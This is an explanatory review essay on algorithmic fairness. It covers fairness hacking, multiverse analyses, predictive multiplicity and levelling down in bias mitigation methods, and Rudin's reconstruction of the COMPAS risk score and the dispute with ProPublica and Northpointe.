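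Reporting a single measure does not prove dishonesty, however. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica said COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high risk score. The tool's owner, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. Each side had a reason for the measure it chose, and Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either of fairness hacking.

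Statistical correction is a partial defence against the first form. The more groups a team tests, the stricter its threshold for each one should be. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. The medical survey has 134 yes-or-no attributes, so the usual 5% becomes 0.04%. For race, the gap in true positive rates was 12.1 points, with an uncorrected interval from 0.3 to 23.8, but the corrected interval included zero. The gap in acceptance rates was 8.4 points, and its corrected interval, from 2.2 to 14.6, still excluded zero.

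A company can also use the correction to hide a real gap, by adding irrelevant attributes to its audit until the intervals are so wide that the gap no longer counts as significant. So it matters that the list of groups is fixed in advance. Meding and Hagendorff recommend this, along with publicly registering the whole plan before the test. They also want researchers to justify their fairness measure by what the model is for. They are less sure about publishing every measure, since some may not make sense for the case.

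### Running every combination

A multiverse analysis takes a different approach. It runs all the combinations of choices and publishes all the results, which leaves nothing to select. The technique comes from psychology, and Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness. Their case study predicts which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. It works as follows:

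1. List the decisions that go into building the model. The case study has nine, including which features to drop, whether to remove small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages, and where to set the cutoff.
2. Write down the options for each decision, including the ones that people normally choose without thinking.
3. Combine every option with every other. Here this gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 models.
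4. Do the same for the evaluation. The team could compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, keep or drop small groups in the test data, and test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in San Francisco. This makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score each model.
5. Train and score everything, look at the full range of results, and calculate which decisions account for most of the variation.

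The fairness score was the equalized odds difference, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 when the team compared all groups on the full test data, and 0 under the most favorable evaluation. A developer could publish that zero, and every number in the report would be correct. An auditor who has the model's decisions and the test data can calculate all 28 scores without retraining anything and see that the zero is the most favorable, without knowing which evaluations the developer tried or why.

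Merging groups can produce such a zero. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the insured people in the largest group, 60% of 300 insured people in a second group and 95% of 400 in a third. If the evaluation merges the second and third groups, the model identifies 560 of 700, or 80%, so the gap between the merged group and the largest group is zero. Without the merge, the largest gap between groups is 35 points.

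The 94.5% figure probably overstates how much honest evaluators would disagree. The smallest racial group makes up about 0.01% of the data, so its true positive rate can depend on a few people and be 0% or 100% by chance. Comparing all groups separately then gives a score near 1 for almost any model. The analysis also includes options that its designers strongly discourage, such as dropping small groups from the test data. They included these options because published papers use them.

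Surprisingly, how the team divided the data into training and test sets, specifically whether it kept the shares of outcomes or racial groups equal in both, influenced fairness the most of the nine design decisions. This decision alone explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, the cutoff for treating people as uninsured explained 8%, and the interaction between the two explained another 31%. For example, treating only the lowest-scoring 10% of people as uninsured gave the least fair models under one way of dividing the data but the fairest on average under the others. Testing the two decisions one at a time would have missed this interaction. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave similar results.

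Training 61,440 models takes a lot of computation, but a random 1% of them was enough to identify the most important decisions. Simson and colleagues warn against using the results to pick the combination of decisions with the best score, which would be fairness hacking on a larger scale. They do not claim that the same decisions matter most in other cases.

Their case study did not include bias mitigation methods, but it could easily be extended to them. For each combination of decisions, a team would score both the original and the mitigated model and record the change. A paper could then report that its method narrowed the gap in, say, 80% of the combinations and widened it in 20%, and identify which decisions separate the two groups.

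### Do the results differ because the contexts differ?

One could argue that these differences between studies are not a problem, because lending is different from sentencing, fairness means different things in each, and a method that suits one may fail in the other. The 2022 study of 17 methods reaches the same conclusion and advises engineers to choose a method for their own application. Vladimirova and colleagues discuss the stronger view that no generative model is fair in the abstract, so each application needs local rules instead of general benchmarks.

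The objection explains some of the variation. Fairness by age and fairness by marital status are different goals, so there is no reason to expect the Bank rankings for the two to agree. If acceptance rates were the right target, a method that equalises them has not failed just because error rates stay unequal. Researchers can also use a formula to predict how balancing a test set will change acceptance rates before they run any experiments.

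Differences in context do not explain the rest. Changing the random seed does not change the context. The 28 evaluations in the multiverse analysis scored the same decisions by the same model. Testing on San Francisco alone might reflect a real local difference, but merging several racial groups into one does not. The three ways of dividing the Bank clients by age all describe calls by the same bank. At most one of them can match the law or policy that applies there, and the papers rarely specify which one is meant. The objection can be tested fairly by asking whether the researchers could have named the relevant difference beforehand and predicted the direction of its effect.

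When contexts do differ, readers need more detail about the experiments. A lender can rely on a published result only if it can tell that the study's groups, outcome, measure and mix of applicants resemble its own. Vladimirova and colleagues also call for more detail in work on generative models, and propose a "Fairness Card" that records the prompts, sampling settings, random seeds, treatment of refusals and scoring method behind each claim. If no published study is similar enough, the lender can test the method on its own data and on slightly altered versions of that data before using it, as Monjezi and colleagues recommend.

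## Who gains and who loses when the gap between groups closes?

Two lenders could follow that advice, test different bias mitigation methods on the same applicants, and get the same accuracy and the same gap between groups, yet turn away different people. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which models with nearly equal overall scores produce different decisions for individuals.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, measure arbitrariness by "ambiguity", the share of people about whom at least two of the competing models disagree. They also prove how high ambiguity can go. Suppose five models each misjudge 20% of the men and 20% of the women, and no two of them misjudge the same person. All five are 80% accurate for both groups, so they look equally good and equally fair. But every person gets a wrong decision from exactly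 one of the five, so the ambiguity is 100%. Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so their ambiguity has to be measured in experiments.

### The same scores, different people

Krco and colleagues developed a framework called FRAME to make such comparisons for bias mitigation. They used Adult, COMPAS, Bank, a Dutch census dataset that is used to predict whether a person has a prestigious job, and a dataset on customers who may default on a payment. For each one, they trained a neural network as the original model and then applied five methods that aim for demographic parity:

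- Reject Option Classification, which changes decisions near the threshold.
- Group thresholds.
- Learning Fair Representations, which rewrites the features.
- Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the first model's output and penalises the first model when the guesses are good.
- Exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models on reweighted data and combines them.

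Three of the methods (group thresholds, adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient) also have versions for equalized odds. Where possible, the team chose settings that gave similar accuracy and similar gaps.

For an original model f and a mitigated model g, the people who get a different decision are:

Δ(g) = all people x for whom f(x) ≠ g(x)

The overlap between several methods is the number of people whose decisions all of the methods change, divided by the number whose decisions at least one method changes. If two methods each change the decisions for 100 people, and 40 people are affected by both, the overlap is 40 / 160 = 25%.

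The overlap between the sets of decisions the methods changed was below 9% on every dataset, for both fairness definitions. On the payment dataset, it was below 2% for the demographic parity methods, but this is weak evidence that they affected different people. Reject Option Classification changed only 0.4% of decisions there and exponentiated gradient changed 18%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 2% even if the larger set had contained the whole smaller one. On Adult, the overlap could have reached 45%, so the methods did affect mostly different people there.

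Different runs of the same method also affected different people. The table shows the share of people whose decision changed in an average run and the share whose decision changed in all ten runs.

| Method | Adult, average run | Adult, all ten runs | COMPAS, average run | COMPAS, all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject Option Classification | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
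| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.06% | 31.1% | 29.7% |

Requiring a change in all ten runs is a strict test, because a person whose decision changes in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of being affected in all ten. Even so, exponentiated gradient affected almost nobody on Adult consistently (0.06% out of 19%).

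Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On the Dutch data, Krco and colleagues report that Reject Option Classification changed 47.7% of decisions. But they also report accuracies of 82.9% for the original model and 74.9% for the mitigated one, and models with those accuracies can disagree about at most 42% of people.

### Five questions about one dataset

FRAME turns the five questions that Krco and colleagues want a report to answer into measurements. On Adult, where "accepting" someone means predicting a high income, the demographic parity methods gave these results:

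| Question | Measure | Result on Adult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people get a different decision? | Δ(g) as a share of everyone | 9% to 19%, depending on the method |
| Are the changes for better or worse? | New acceptances and new rejections, by group | With exponentiated gradient, over 37% of the changes rejected a woman or accepted a man |
| What share does the new model accept? | Acceptance rate of each group | From about 9% to about 17% |
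| What sort of people are affected? | A statistical model that tries to tell apart the people affected by two methods | Women affected by two of the methods differed in marital status and education |
| Does any subgroup still face a gap? | Ratio of acceptance rates in ten age bands | Among people under 26, one sex's rate was less than half the other's for most methods |

The fourth result is the weakest because different features separated the affected groups when the team retrained the methods. The result therefore applies to one set of trained models, not to the methods in general. The fifth shows that averages can mislead, since the same models had ratios above 90% for the whole population.

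The acceptance rates show most clearly who paid for the smaller gap:

| Model | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| Reject Option Classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

The three mitigated models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other in accuracy, and all nearly equalise the two rates. Exponentiated gradient is not a fair comparison because its accuracy was only 77%. Out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, Learning Fair Representations would accept 105 fewer men and 91 more women than the original model. Reject Option Classification would only level down, accepting 186 fewer men and no more women.

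### What happens to each group across many tasks

In 2025, Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern on a larger scale. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks, each of which used one of four model types and one of eight pairings of a dataset with a protected attribute. They repeated each of the 256 combinations of method and task 20 times and counted statistically significant changes.

| | Rose | No significant change | Fell |
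| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate, better-off group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Acceptance rate, worse-off group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positive rate, better-off group | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| True positive rate, worse-off group | 142 | 103 | 11 |

With reweighing, for example, the better-off group's average acceptance rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6%, while the worse-off group's rose from 34.8% to 38.5%. Larger reductions in the gap went with larger gains for the worse-off group and larger losses for the better-off group. Among four groups defined by two attributes, such as sex and race, the most favoured usually lost and the least favoured usually gained. The second most favoured group gained about as often as it lost.

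Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with earlier studies of image and language models, in which mitigation often hurt the better-off group without helping the worst-off, or hurt everyone. The difference may arise because large image models fit their training data almost perfectly and then do worse on new data once a fairness constraint is added. The models in the 2025 study still made errors on 9% of their training data, and the groups' gains and losses were similar on training data and new data.

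The worse-off group's acceptance rate fell in only 8 of the 256 combinations, so mitigation rarely made both groups worse off on these datasets. Some levelling down may still have occurred, because the worse-off group did not gain significantly in 92 combinations, and some of the better-off group's 133 losses may have been in those. The counts are separate for each group, so they don't show how often this happened. Four of the 32 tasks also rely on the flawed sex attribute in German Credit.

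The team also tried to help one group without hurting the other. They applied MirrorFair, the method they considered the best available, only to the worse-off group and left everyone else with the original decision. Compared with using MirrorFair on everyone, this raised the better-off group's acceptance rate in 19 of the 32 tasks, with almost no difference for the worse-off group and about the same accuracy. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one, so a paper that reported only accuracy and the gap would make this version look worse. But this version also raised the overall acceptance rate by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, and a lender would have to fund the extra loans.

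### The argument against levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is a predictable result of how the field defines success. Its main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients.

Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop cancer, and that the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The hospital can first flag more borderline Black patients, which raises their number to 70 but causes more false alarms, and going further would cause more than the hospital can accept. It can still close the remaining 10-point gap by flagging fewer borderline white patients, until the system catches only 70 of their cancers too. This second step makes the system fair by this measure, but ten more white patients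 who will develop cancer miss their follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

Standard methods take the second step because it reduces accuracy only a little. If a person has a probability s of repaying a loan, rejecting them is right with probability 1 − s and accepting them is right with probability s. Changing a rejection to an acceptance therefore loses (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s correct decisions on average, which is 0.10 for someone at 0.45 and 0.40 for someone at 0.30. Changing an acceptance to a rejection for someone at 0.55 also loses 0.10. If the two groups are the same size, accepting a woman at 0.45 and rejecting a man at 0.55 narrows the gap by as much as accepting two women, one at 0.45 and one at 0.30. The first option loses 0.20 correct decisions and the second loses 0.50, so a method that closes the gap while keeping as much accuracy as possible will accept one woman and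 reject one man.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether ordinary software behaves this way by running tutorial code from the two main toolkits. They used exponentiated gradient from Fairlearn on Adult, with slightly larger models than in the tutorial, and reweighing from AIF360 on German Credit. In each case the worse-off group's figures rose and the better-off group's fell. The toolkits' default reports don't show the fall because they give only the difference between the groups.

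Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and distinguish it from levelling down. The disagreement is partly about words, because Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for any loss to the better-off group that was not necessary for the other group's gain, even if the other group does gain. Whether a loss was necessary depends on whether favourable decisions are limited. In the earlier example of 600 men and 400 women, a lender with money for 420 loans can lend to another woman only by turning down a man. Cancer warnings are usually not limited in this way, although Mittelstadt and colleagues mention that a health authority may be able to screen only a fixed share of the population. A report would therefore need to state any such limit.

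They argue that levelling down harms people without benefiting anyone where good performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. They also argue that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and uses up an opportunity to improve that group's situation. They concede that levelling down could sometimes be justified, but conclude that the field does not measure or report enough to make that case. They instead propose minimum rates, such as a share of cancers that the system must find in every group. Results for the worse-off group then have to improve, but the other group's results don't have to get worse.

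### A new order within each group

Group rates can't show whether the right members of a group gained. Goethals and colleagues therefore compared how models rank people before and after mitigation, using the Kendall tau coefficient:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ) / 2. The table gives this share for the women in the Adult dataset. It also gives the probability that the model ranks a random high-earning woman above a random low-earning one, which was 81% for the original model.

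| Method | Pairs of women in a new order | High earner ranked above low earner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11% | 83% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 14% | 82% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 18% | 79% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 50% | 50% |

After Learning Fair Representations, the ranking among women was no better than a random shuffle. Adversarial debiasing also reordered about one pair in nine, but the new order was slightly more accurate than the old one. The number of reordered pairs is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not enough to judge a method by. These results are for default settings, and Krco and colleagues obtained a much better model from Learning Fair Representations by tuning it.

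The coefficient τ does not capture one kind of arbitrariness. A post-processing method for equalized odds in AIF360 leaves all scores unchanged, so τ is 1, but it flips decisions at random within each group until the groups' error rates match. A man with a very high score can lose his place while a man with a lower score keeps his, and a second run would affect different people.

### Do fairness constraints make decisions more arbitrary?

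A fairness constraint can increase arbitrariness, even though it rules out some models. Long and colleagues give a simple example in which a model accepts everyone above a threshold on a single feature, and only one threshold has the lowest error. At that threshold, the average gap between groups in true and false positive rates is 0.15. A rule that limits the gap to 0.10 excludes this model and leaves two others tied for best, one with a higher threshold and one with a lower one. The decision for anyone between those two thresholds then depends on which model the developer happens to pick.

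To test real methods, the team trained ten original models on the same data with different random seeds, applied mitigation to each, and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten. On data about American high school students, mitigation left about half of the students with consistent predictions. For 20% of them, the prediction became comparable to a coin flip.

On Brazilian exam data, mitigation cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 28 points to 4 and reduced accuracy only from 67% to 66%. But with exponentiated gradient and Reject Option Classification, scores became steadier for the more stable half of people and much less steady for the other half. A third method produced models that gave the same prediction for 90% of people, and the researchers did not consider the remaining disagreement a concern. The increase in variation therefore depended on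 the method, but not much on how strict the constraint was, since strict and loose versions of exponentiated gradient showed about the same variation.

The finding on Reject Option Classification seems to conflict with FRAME, where the method affected the same people in all ten runs. The results differ because Krco and colleagues applied the method repeatedly to one original model, while Long and colleagues applied it to ten. The method involves no randomness, but it can amplify small differences between the models it starts from.

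Averaging the scores of several mitigated models reduces the problem. On the Brazilian data, averages of 30 models varied no more than single original models did, and the gap stayed small.

### Is anyone entitled to the original decision?

All of these comparisons use the original model as the baseline, but one can object that nobody is entitled to its decisions. On this view, a man who got a loan only because the model favoured men loses nothing he was entitled to if mitigation reverses the decision. Counting him as harmed would mean judging mitigation by the biased decisions it was meant to correct.

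The objection is sound as far as it goes, and it is a good reason not to read a large number of changed decisions as a large amount of harm. But people can have claims that don't rest on the original decision. Krco and colleagues' results for equalized odds on Adult, split by actual income, give an example:

| People accepted | Original | Adversarial debiasing | Group thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
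| High-earning men | 65% | 55% | 54% |
| High-earning women | 57% | 63% | 57% |
| Low-earning men | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Low-earning women | 2% | 6% | 5% |

The two mitigated models have almost the same accuracy, 83.4% and 83.3%. Under both, about one high-earning man in ten loses a correct decision. With adversarial debiasing, more high-earning women get a correct decision. With group thresholds, the share of high-earning women who get one does not change, and low-income women are the only women who gain as a group. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, a high-earning man who loses a correct decision can object without appealing to the old model's decision. Such a complaint is weaker where the outcomes are themselves biased, as the arrests in COMPAS may be.

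People may also want to know why they were affected when someone similar was not. Goethals and colleagues say that a sudden downgrade by a random intervention does not feel fair to the individual. A partial reply is that most methods in the FRAME study mainly changed decisions about people whose original scores were close to the threshold. The model could barely separate those people, and a lottery among people with such similar scores can be defensible if the lender admits to using one.

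### Would plain retraining have changed as many decisions?

The second objection casts more doubt on the numbers. Many mitigation methods train a new model, and retraining alone changes some decisions.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how many. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data, without mitigation, and calculated each person's "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree about them. If B₁ of B models accept a person and B₀ reject them, it is:

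self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

If all 101 models accept a person, that person's score is 1. If 83 accept and 18 reject, the score is 0.70. An even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible score.

On COMPAS, two random forests (models that combine many decision trees) had less than a 70% chance of agreeing for about half of the people, including nearly a quarter for whom the chance was about 50%. This implies that two such models disagree about roughly 20% of people or more, since a quarter of people with a 50% chance of disagreement and another quarter with at least a 30% chance already contribute that much. The mitigation methods in the FRAME study changed between 14% and 31% of decisions on COMPAS. Predictions on Adult were more stable, with more than a 90% chance of agreement for most people.

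The comparison is rough because Cooper and colleagues varied the training data, which probably causes more disagreement than changing only the random seed, and Krco and colleagues used neural networks. But the FRAME study did not include a comparison with plain retraining, so nobody can tell how many of the changes from its three retraining methods were due to mitigation. The same is true of the reordering that Goethals and colleagues found. Reject Option Classification and group thresholds adjust the existing model's outputs without retraining it, so all of the changes they made on COMPAS (14% and 16% of decisions) came from mitigation.

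Cooper and colleagues go further and conclude that most of the standard datasets show little unfairness, even before any mitigation, once this arbitrariness is taken into account. Their remedy is to have many models vote and to make no prediction when the models disagree too much about a person. With one version of this rule, nearly half of the people in COMPAS would get no prediction from random forests, so the small gaps are measured only on the easier cases. The result also depends on the setup. Their ordinary COMPAS models had an average gap of about 2 points in false positive rates, while Krco and colleagues' original network had gaps of 24 to 25 points in both true and false positive rates. The two teams grouped people differently, and Cooper and colleagues did not train on the protected attribute, which may explain part of the difference.

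An experiment could separate the effect of mitigation from that of retraining:

1. Train, say, 20 original models on the same data, changing only the random seed.
2. Train 20 mitigated models on the same data with the same seeds.
3. For each person, calculate the share of original models and the share of mitigated models that accept them.
4. Compare the two shares, and report the results by group and by true outcome.

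Suppose 19 of the 20 original models and 3 of the 20 mitigated ones accept Anna. Mitigation has clearly hurt her chances. Ben gets 11 acceptances before mitigation and 9 after, so his decision was close to a coin flip both times. A study that compared one original model with one mitigated model would still record a changed decision for Ben about half the time.

Long and colleagues trained most of the models this requires, but they compared how much the scores varied before and after mitigation, not whose chances changed. They warn that repeated retraining is impractical for large models, but it is quick on the usual fairness datasets, where Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in roughly ten hours of computing.

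## Why does Cynthia Rudin put transparency before fairness?

Researchers can measure gaps and count changed decisions without ever seeing how a model works. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks they should insist on seeing it first. Rudin and colleagues published the final version of their article on COMPAS in 2020, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* printed it with six replies, one of them from the tool's owner. Their argument has four steps:

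1. Definitions of fairness conflict, so a debate about whether a score is fair may never end in an agreed answer.
2. Transparency is within reach. Short public formulas based on age and past offences predict new arrests about as well as more complicated models, and academics are willing to develop them at no cost to the courts.
3. Secrecy lets mistakes pass unnoticed. These include typing errors in a defendant's record, errors in the tool's own manual and errors in outside studies of the tool.
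4. Being able to check one's own score is a form of procedural fairness, whichever definition of equal treatment the score satisfies.

Rudin and colleagues accept that equal treatment of groups matters too, so the argument is only about which demand comes first.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* reports that it has assessed more than a million people. It is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), for example, examines how well it works at a jail in New Mexico. The answers to its 137 questions come from defendants and from criminal records. For each type of risk, such as any new offence or a violent one, the software calculates a raw score and converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population.

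In ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, journalists compared these scores with later arrests in Broward County. Rodà, in *The COMPAS case*, rechecked their counts in 2025 and found them accurate:

| | Black, low score | Black, medium or high | White, low score | White, medium or high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not arrested again | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Arrested again | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

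ProPublica based its charge of bias on the score's error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. By Northpointe's measure, the score was slightly harsher on white defendants, since 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest, compared with 63% of Black defendants with such a score.

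Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict between their standards from one formula. If p is the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share of its medium and high scorers with a new arrest, and t its true positive rate, then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

In ProPublica's data, the recidivism rate is 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. If the score had been equally reliable for both groups, so that 60% of the defendants it flagged as high risk reoffended and it flagged 65% of those who reoffended, the false positive rates would still have been 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

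ProPublica had also made a mistake, which outsiders could find because it had published its data. Barenstein (2019) discovered in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the journalists had kept too many people with a new arrest. This raised the overall share of such people from 36.2% to 45.1%, so both values of p above are probably too high, but the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

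Rudin's criticism is mainly about the journalists' second piece of evidence, a regression. This is a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Among defendants of the same sex and age band, with the same number of earlier offences and a similar charge, the odds of a medium or high score were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) had already objected that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show racial bias. Rudin and colleagues tried to find out what the score depended on.

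### Rebuilding a secret score

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violent score. With the weights numbered, it reads:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide gives no values for the weights, so nobody can use it to calculate a score. The last three terms are subscales, which combine several answers in a way the company does not disclose. Rudin and colleagues had scores for 11,757 people awaiting trial, but public records supplied only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items used in the general and violent scores. They had all four items on criminal involvement and most of those on violence and noncompliance, but none of the 22 on work, education and drugs.

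They couldn't recover the whole formula from this, so they looked for people whose scores would depend only on age. For example, a man first arrested at 30 might have a job, no drug problem and no criminal history. If all his subscales are zero, only his age affects his score, and no other 30-year-old should score lower, because other answers can only add points. On a plot of raw scores against age, the lowest point at each age therefore shows the effect of age alone. If the equation in the guide is right, these points form a straight line.

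In Broward County they form a curve. The reconstruction went as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the lowest scores, and discard anyone more than 0.05 points below it as a probable error in the recorded age. This removed fewer than ten people for each score.
2. Select people whose current age equals their age at first arrest and who have zeros on all the known items. There were 100 of them for the general score and 92 for the violent one.
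3. Fit a chain of straight segments to the lower edge of their scores.
4. Subtract the fitted value from everyone's score. The remainder is the part that age does not explain.
5. Try to predict the remainder from criminal history, once with race and once without, and compare the errors.

For the general score, the fitted curve is:

- up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
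- from 49.82: −0.021 × age − 1.534

These formulas, and the similar ones for the violent score, give the following minimum scores:

| Age | General score | Violent score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | −1.30 | −2.29 |
| 30 | −1.86 | −3.21 |
| 40 | −2.28 | −3.75 |
| 50 | −2.58 | −4.17 |
| 60 | −2.79 | −4.43 |

The minimum violent score falls by 0.93 points between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.26 between 50 and 60. If the score fell linearly with age, the two drops would be equal.

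The method assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. It also assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms and that only the two age terms can lower it. Rudin and colleagues could check the first assumption only for the items they had. They found as many as seven people of the same age with the same lowest score, which would be unlikely if hidden answers were adding different amounts. They also tested whether the curve bends merely because there are more young defendants, and therefore more extreme scores at young ages. Limiting the data to 150 people per age left the curve almost unchanged, but only Northpointe can confirm the result.

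### Did the score depend on race?

ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fell in the same band, although the fitted curve puts the younger one's minimum general score about 0.8 points higher. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. With such wide bands, part of the effect of youth can therefore show up in the regression as an effect of race.

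Race added little to predictions of the remainder left after the age curve was subtracted. The table gives the root mean square error for four types of model. This error is roughly the typical distance, in raw points, between a predicted and an actual remainder.

| | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
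| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Knowing a defendant's race cut the error by about 2% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

"At most weakly" is a fair description, but it doesn't mean "not at all", because an overall error rate is not very sensitive to a modest difference between groups. If two groups of equal size differed by an average of 0.22 points for reasons that the other features do not capture, adding race to a linear model would cut its error from 0.573 to 0.562, exactly as in the table. For someone in their twenties, 0.22 points is about the effect of a four-year difference in age.

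Most of the score also remained unexplained. An error of 0.5 points corresponds to about nine years of age for a young defendant, and criminal history reduced it surprisingly little. The missing items on work, education and drugs may account for this, and Rudin and colleagues expected those items to correlate strongly with race. So they have good evidence that ProPublica handled age badly, but weaker evidence about the rest of the formula.

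### A model that uses only age

Rudin and colleagues tested the simplest formula they could find to show how making a formula public changes the debate. It predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for African Americans than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. These differences make the rule biased by ProPublica's standard, even though it uses only age.

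Rudin and colleagues overstate the result when they write in the abstract that this rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS. In ProPublica's figures, the corresponding gaps for COMPAS are 21 and 20 points, and they write later in the article that COMPAS seems more unfair than the rule. A simple model based on age and the number of earlier offences, which they cite from other work, matches COMPAS more closely.

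The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove that a model uses race. Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica's regression undermined its use of error rates as evidence. They say that by holding age and criminal history constant, the journalists accepted that a score based on those two factors would be fair, so raw error rates that ignore both cannot be evidence of bias. This argument is less convincing because the two analyses measure different things. A defendant with a wrongly high score may have a grievance even if age explains why his group has more such errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the use of true and false positive rates.

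People who disagree about the age rule at least know what they disagree about. One person can object to treating youth as a risk, and another can propose comparing Black and white defendants only within the same age group. Rudin and colleagues mention that second option and its drawback, that any policy aimed at young people affects African Americans more. With COMPAS, the two sides have to establish what the score uses before they can have this argument.

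### Checking one's own score

The case for transparency as procedural fairness rests on people like Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the error on his form only afterwards. He still could not get the decision changed, because he could see the inputs but not the formula, and so had no way to show that the error had affected his score.

No one knows how often such errors matter. Rudin and colleagues suggest that if 1% of answers are wrong, a questionnaire with over 100 items could have several errors for almost everyone. That estimate is too high. At that error rate, if errors are independent, a person answering 137 questions has a 75% chance of at least one error and a 40% chance of two or more. The violent score uses at most 26 of the questions, so the chance that an error affects it is at most about 23%. That would still be many people,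 given how widely the tool is used.

The researchers also looked for suspicious scores. One man had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible, despite 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Among older defendants, additional years barely lower the score, and according to the company's documentation no factor other than age lowers it. Rudin and colleagues therefore think someone entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. But the mistake could also be in the public records. Rudin and colleagues later made this point about one of ProPublica's examples, a white man with a low score and, supposedly, three convictions for drunk driving. In the court database they found two such cases, both from the same day.

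With a short public formula, a defendant or prosecutor can recalculate a risk score before the hearing, although the formula does not prevent typing errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. The system rated his risk too low, and they write that he murdered a bystander after his release.

### Northpointe's reply

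Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the equation was an informal description in a guide for practitioners. They wrote that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope, and that Rudin and colleagues were therefore wrong to treat the equation as a technical specification.

In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They took Northpointe's reply as a sign that the company transforms age, as they had conjectured. Northpointe's defence is plausible for a manual that omits all the weights. But it also means that a court official who reads the manual cannot learn how age affects the score, which was the original complaint.

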